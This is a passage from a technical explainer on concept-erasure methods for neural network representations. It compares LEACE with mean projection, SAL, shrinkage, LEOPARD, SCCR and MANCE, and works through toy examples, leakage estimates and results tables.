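where Q is the SAL matrix, and solve a quadratic equation for the α that makes the total variance equal to tr(Σ). The mixture still guards Z, and its edit size is never larger than SAL's, because edit size is a convex function of the matrix. They report that this stopped the divergence in practice.

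The mixture is also a projection. P and Q have the same kernel, so PQ = P and QP = Q, which makes the mixture equal to its own square. With one concept column, the mixture's excess variance is (1 − α)² times that of mean projection. On the four points, α = ½ gives the line of slope ½ from the earlier example, with a maximum stretch of 1.12.

If a program computes P and the total variance from the same Σ, by the argument above the check should never fail in exact arithmetic, so a failure is a sign of a numerical problem. The cause is worth finding before mixing in SAL. Passing the check does not protect against unusual inputs. In the example where X₂ is always 0, every mixture with α above zero still raises the total variance.

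### Errors in the class means

For a yes-or-no concept, mean projection needs only the two class means. LEACE also needs the covariance matrix Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for a representation the size of BERT's. Errors in the class means weaken guardedness on new data, while errors in Σ only make the edit larger.

Write ĉ for the estimate of c and e for its error, so that ĉ = c + e. Both methods send ĉ to zero, which leaves

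Pc = −Pe.

The covariance that survives in new data is therefore the estimation error after projection. Mean projection can't lengthen this error, but LEACE can.

Suppose we fit both edits on three of the four points and leave out (−1, 0). The mean for Z = 1 is then (1, 2) and the mean for Z = −1 is (0, −1). Their difference is (1, 3) when it should be (0, 2), so both edits move points in the wrong direction. Applied to all four points, the LEACE edit leaves a covariance with Z of (−0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71. Mean projection leaves (−0.3, 0.1), which has length 0.32.

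But LEACE's output does not contain more linear information about Z. In both outputs, every coordinate is a multiple of X₁ − Z/2 plus a constant, so a new linear probe recovers Z with an R² of 0.2 from either one. This follows from the equal-predictions theorem, because both edits have the same kernel, the line along ĉ. The larger covariance matters only for a regularized probe or one fixed in advance.

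A rough calculation shows how much leakage to expect. Take two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same covariance, and let n be the number of independent examples used for fitting. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the error in ĉ is about Var(Z) times d/n, while that of c itself is Var(Z) times R². After either edit, a linear probe with plenty of new data can then reach an R² of about

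R²(d/n)/(R² + d/n).

With d = 768, an original R² of 0.86 and 7,680 examples, the remaining R² is about 0.09, enough for 62% accuracy. With 260,000 examples, roughly the size of the training set of biographies, accuracy falls to about 52%.

Testing the edit on the data used to fit it can't reveal this leakage because, as He and colleagues point out, the best linear probe on that data performs at chance by construction. Testing a probe on held-out data is informative, though the result applies only to that probe. In their experiments, they split the images by person or by patient.

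The usage example in EleutherAI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the guide to its code library, fits the eraser on 2,048 artificial points with 128 features. It then trains a logistic regression on the same points and confirms that all the regression's weights are below 0.0001. This shows that the code works but does not measure leakage on new data.

### Errors in the covariance matrix

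An error in Σ affects only the readout, and inverting Σ makes such errors worse. Along a principal axis with variance λ, the probe's weight is the covariance with Z divided by λ. If the true variance is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the weight doubles, although the error is tiny compared with the variance along other axes. Small samples also bias the estimates, making the smallest variances too small and the largest too large. If the data are white and n is four times d, for instance, the estimated variances run from about 0.25 to 2.25, although the true variances are all 1.

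With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions. A linear probe can then usually fit the labels perfectly, so LEACE's edit looks as small as the oracle's on the fitting data. On new data, the probe's predictions are partly noise, and the edit is larger.

The comparison with signal detection gives a rule of thumb for how far LEACE's edit exceeds the minimum when the covariance is estimated. For n samples of normally distributed data in d dimensions and a known c, weights computed from the estimated covariance achieve on average (n − d + 2)/(n + 1) of the best signal-to-noise ratio. The edit grows as that share falls. With d = 768, it is about twice the minimum when n = 1,536 and about 11% above it when n = 7,680.

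Mean projection does not have this problem. At both sample sizes, it beats unregularized LEACE when its edit is only 5% larger than the true minimum, which can happen when the variances are nearly equal, but it does much worse than LEACE when its edit is ten times the minimum.

### What shrinkage trades away

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance Σ̂ with

(1 − η)Σ̂ + ηmI,

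where m is the average of the estimated variances and η lies between 0 and 1. According to scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation*, part of the manual of a popular machine-learning library, shrinkage narrows the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and choosing η means trading bias against variance. For LEACE, η = 0 gives the ordinary edit and η = 1 gives mean projection. Any η above zero also costs LEACE its exact equivariance.

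EleutherAI's library adopted shrinkage in 2023. As norabelrose explained in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* (2023), an issue on GitHub, the purpose was to make the estimates robust to small samples. The code first used a formula designed for normal data, then switched to one that makes no assumption about the distribution. The newer formula simplifies to

η = (d/n)/(s/m)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimated variances. On white data with a large d, η comes out close to 1, so the library's LEACE becomes mean projection, which is the best edit in that case. If s is twice m and there are ten examples per dimension, η is only 0.025.

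Even this little shrinkage can matter when the concept has a component along a low-variance axis. In the earlier example, κ is 1,000 and 1% of ‖c‖² lies along the axis of smallest variance. Suppose there are just two axes, with variances 1,000 and 1, and Σ̂ is exactly right.

| Weight on the identity, η | Edit size |
|---|---|
| 0 (LEACE) | 91 |
| 0.01 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 539 |
| 1 (mean projection) | 990 |

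Shrinkage overstates the variance of the low-variance axis, from which LEACE mostly reads the concept. At η = 0.05, the estimated variance rises from 1 to about 26, and LEACE loses half of its advantage over mean projection. If the small variance had been a sampling accident, the same adjustment would have prevented a bad readout. We can't tell from Σ̂ alone whether the small variance is real, so it is better to compare edit sizes on held-out data for several values of η.

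### Preserving the distances between points

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* bases its case for orthogonal projection on the distances between points. The paper introduces LEOPARD, which aims to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that gives the classes the same distribution, not just the same mean. It measures the remaining difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with the right kernel, is zero only if they are identical.

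The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version first removes the linear signal with an orthogonalized form of LEACE, because approximately matching whole distributions can leave a small difference between the means. Requiring orthogonality rules out trivial solutions such as mapping everything to a constant.

Its experiments compare LEACE with cascaded LEOPARD on three datasets: gender in GloVe word vectors, gender in BERT embeddings of biographies, and race in tweets, as indicated by dialect. They test whether a nonlinear classifier can recover the concept after each edit.

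| Data | Edit | Dimensions kept | Concept accuracy | Neighbour overlap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | None | 300 | 100.0% | 1.00 | – |
| GloVe | LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 0.94 | – |
| GloVe | LEOPARD | 275 | 87.3% | 0.87 | – |
| GloVe | LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 0.76 | – |
| Biographies | None | 768 | 99.4% | – | 80.0% |
| Biographies | LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | – | 79.8% |
| Biographies | LEOPARD | 750 | 97.1% | – | 79.1% |
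| Biographies | LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | – | 65.5% |
| Tweets | None | 300 | 88.0% | – | 75.8% |
| Tweets | LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | – | 75.7% |
| Tweets | LEOPARD | 75 | 73.3% | – | 73.5% |

LEOPARD hides the concept far better, but LEACE preserves more of everything else, including the neighbourhoods that orthogonal projection is meant to preserve. The main reason is probably that LEACE removes one or two dimensions, while LEOPARD removes between 18 and 618. The table therefore can't show whether an orthogonal projection preserves distances better than an oblique one of the same rank. Testing this would require comparing LEACE with SAL. The overlap measure is also coarse, because it counts half of the dataset as each word's neighbours.

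The least-squares argument applies to distances too. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the data, an edit changes the vector between them by (P − I)(X − X′). When the edit preserves the mean, the mean squared length of this change is twice the edit size of P. So among the affine edits that guard Z, LEACE also changes the differences between points least on average. The distances between the four points are as follows.

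| Pairs of points | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1, 0); (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) and (−1, 0); (1, 0) and (−1, −2) | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| (1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 4.47 | 2 | 2.83 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

LEACE gets two of the six distances exactly right and mean projection gets one. But LEACE lengthens the last distance, which an orthogonal projection never does.

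LEOPARD's success with nonlinear classifiers does not depend on orthogonality either. One could keep the kernel that LEOPARD finds and choose the range as LEACE does. Projections with the same kernel can be computed from each other, so this would leave exactly the same information about the concept, linear or not, while changing the representations less.

The paper acknowledges that linear projections limit LEOPARD in another way. In the tweets, hiding race from a nonlinear classifier required removing most of the dimensions, which made sentiment predictions less accurate. The authors plan to try nonlinear edits instead.

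### When the concept covers every direction

Some failures affect both kinds of projection. For example, when C has full rank, exact erasure deletes everything. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* encountered this problem while studying what medical models' embeddings add to the features that experts use. The "concept" in that case is an entire embedding of the expert's features.

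The paper's toy example has four independent factors, S, A, F₁ and F₂, each with variance 1. The model's embedding contains all four at different scales. The expert embedding contains S itself, along with a noisy copy of A (correlation 0.7) and very noisy copies of F₁ and F₂ (correlation 0.3 each). The aim is to remove S and A, which the expert embedding largely captures, and to keep F₁ and F₂.

All four factors covary with the expert embedding, so exact LEACE deletes them all, as full-rank SAL would. Oracle LEACE, which subtracts a regression on the expert embedding, avoids this but leaves much of A behind. The paper's method, shared canonical component removal (SCCR), removes only the stronger associations. The table gives the R² of the best linear readout of each factor.

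| Edit | A | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LEACE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression on the expert embedding | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SCCR, threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

SCCR works like LEACE with a cut-off:

1. Whiten both embeddings, after adding a multiple of the identity to each covariance matrix.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the covariance between the whitened embeddings. The singular values are regularized canonical correlations, which measure how strongly pairs of directions in the two embeddings are correlated.
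3. Project out the directions whose correlation is at or above a threshold τ.
4. Undo the whitening.

This is exactly LEACE if the identity isn't added and τ is below every nonzero correlation. SAL also has a threshold, but it ranks directions by covariance. If F₁ had a much larger scale in both embeddings, SAL could remove it before A, even though F₁'s correlation with the expert view is only 0.3. Canonical correlations don't change with scale, apart from the effect of the added identity.

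The tradeoff is that SCCR does not guarantee guardedness. A linear probe can still use F₁ to predict the expert's noisy copy of it. That suits the paper's purpose, but not someone who needs to hide a protected attribute.

The choice of threshold τ also depends on how the covariance is estimated. During training, SCCR computes its covariance matrices from small batches and has to add more of the identity, which lowers the apparent correlations. After training, it recomputes the matrices from the whole training set and freezes the edit. The paper therefore recommends choosing τ on the scale of the final correlations. It also proves that small covariance errors change the edit only slightly, as long as no true correlation is too close to τ.

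In a version with images and learned embeddings, where A's copy had a correlation of 0.95, SCCR reduced the linear R² for A to 0.05 and kept 0.71 for F₁ and 0.64 for F₂. A probe with quadratic terms still recovered A with an R² of 0.82.

### Nonlinear recovery and natural data

No choice of range can prevent that kind of nonlinear recovery. Suppose that after the edit, one class has scores of 2 and −2 and the other has scores of 1 and −1, each equally often. Both means are zero, so the scores linearly guard the class, but squaring them separates the classes perfectly.

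*MANCE* treats LEACE as a first stage for this reason. LEACE equalises the class means, and a second projection then removes the two directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differ most. The main method follows, and changes each vector differently:

1. Train a nonlinear probe and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each vector.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and the main directions in which they vary.
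3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, with more weight on the ones where the neighbours vary more.
4. Remove some or all of the vector's component along the result, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method repeats these steps and retrains the probe every eight rounds. It is based on the idea that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, and that edits that stay near it do less damage to other concepts. LEACE and mean projection do not account for this region, because they move every point along the same few directions.

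The experiments cover 119 settings, including 13 language models and 40 image attributes. Running MANCE after INLP, LEACE or an earlier nonlinear method consistently reduced what a probe could recover, with little harm to other concepts. When the first stage was closed-form, MANCE also balanced erasure and preservation of other concepts better than similar updates that could move in any direction. These results support keeping probe-guided edits near natural data, but the experiments did not test whether an oblique projection stays nearer to it than an orthogonal one.

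A small edit may not end near natural data. On the four points, LEACE moves (1, 2) and (1, 0) to (1, 1), where the dataset has no point. Mean projection moves both to (1, 0), which is one of the original points, even though its edit size is twice as large. With more data, (1, 1) might prove to be an ordinary representation, but we can't tell from edit size alone.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers while preserving the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, they note, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and finding it to erase it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.
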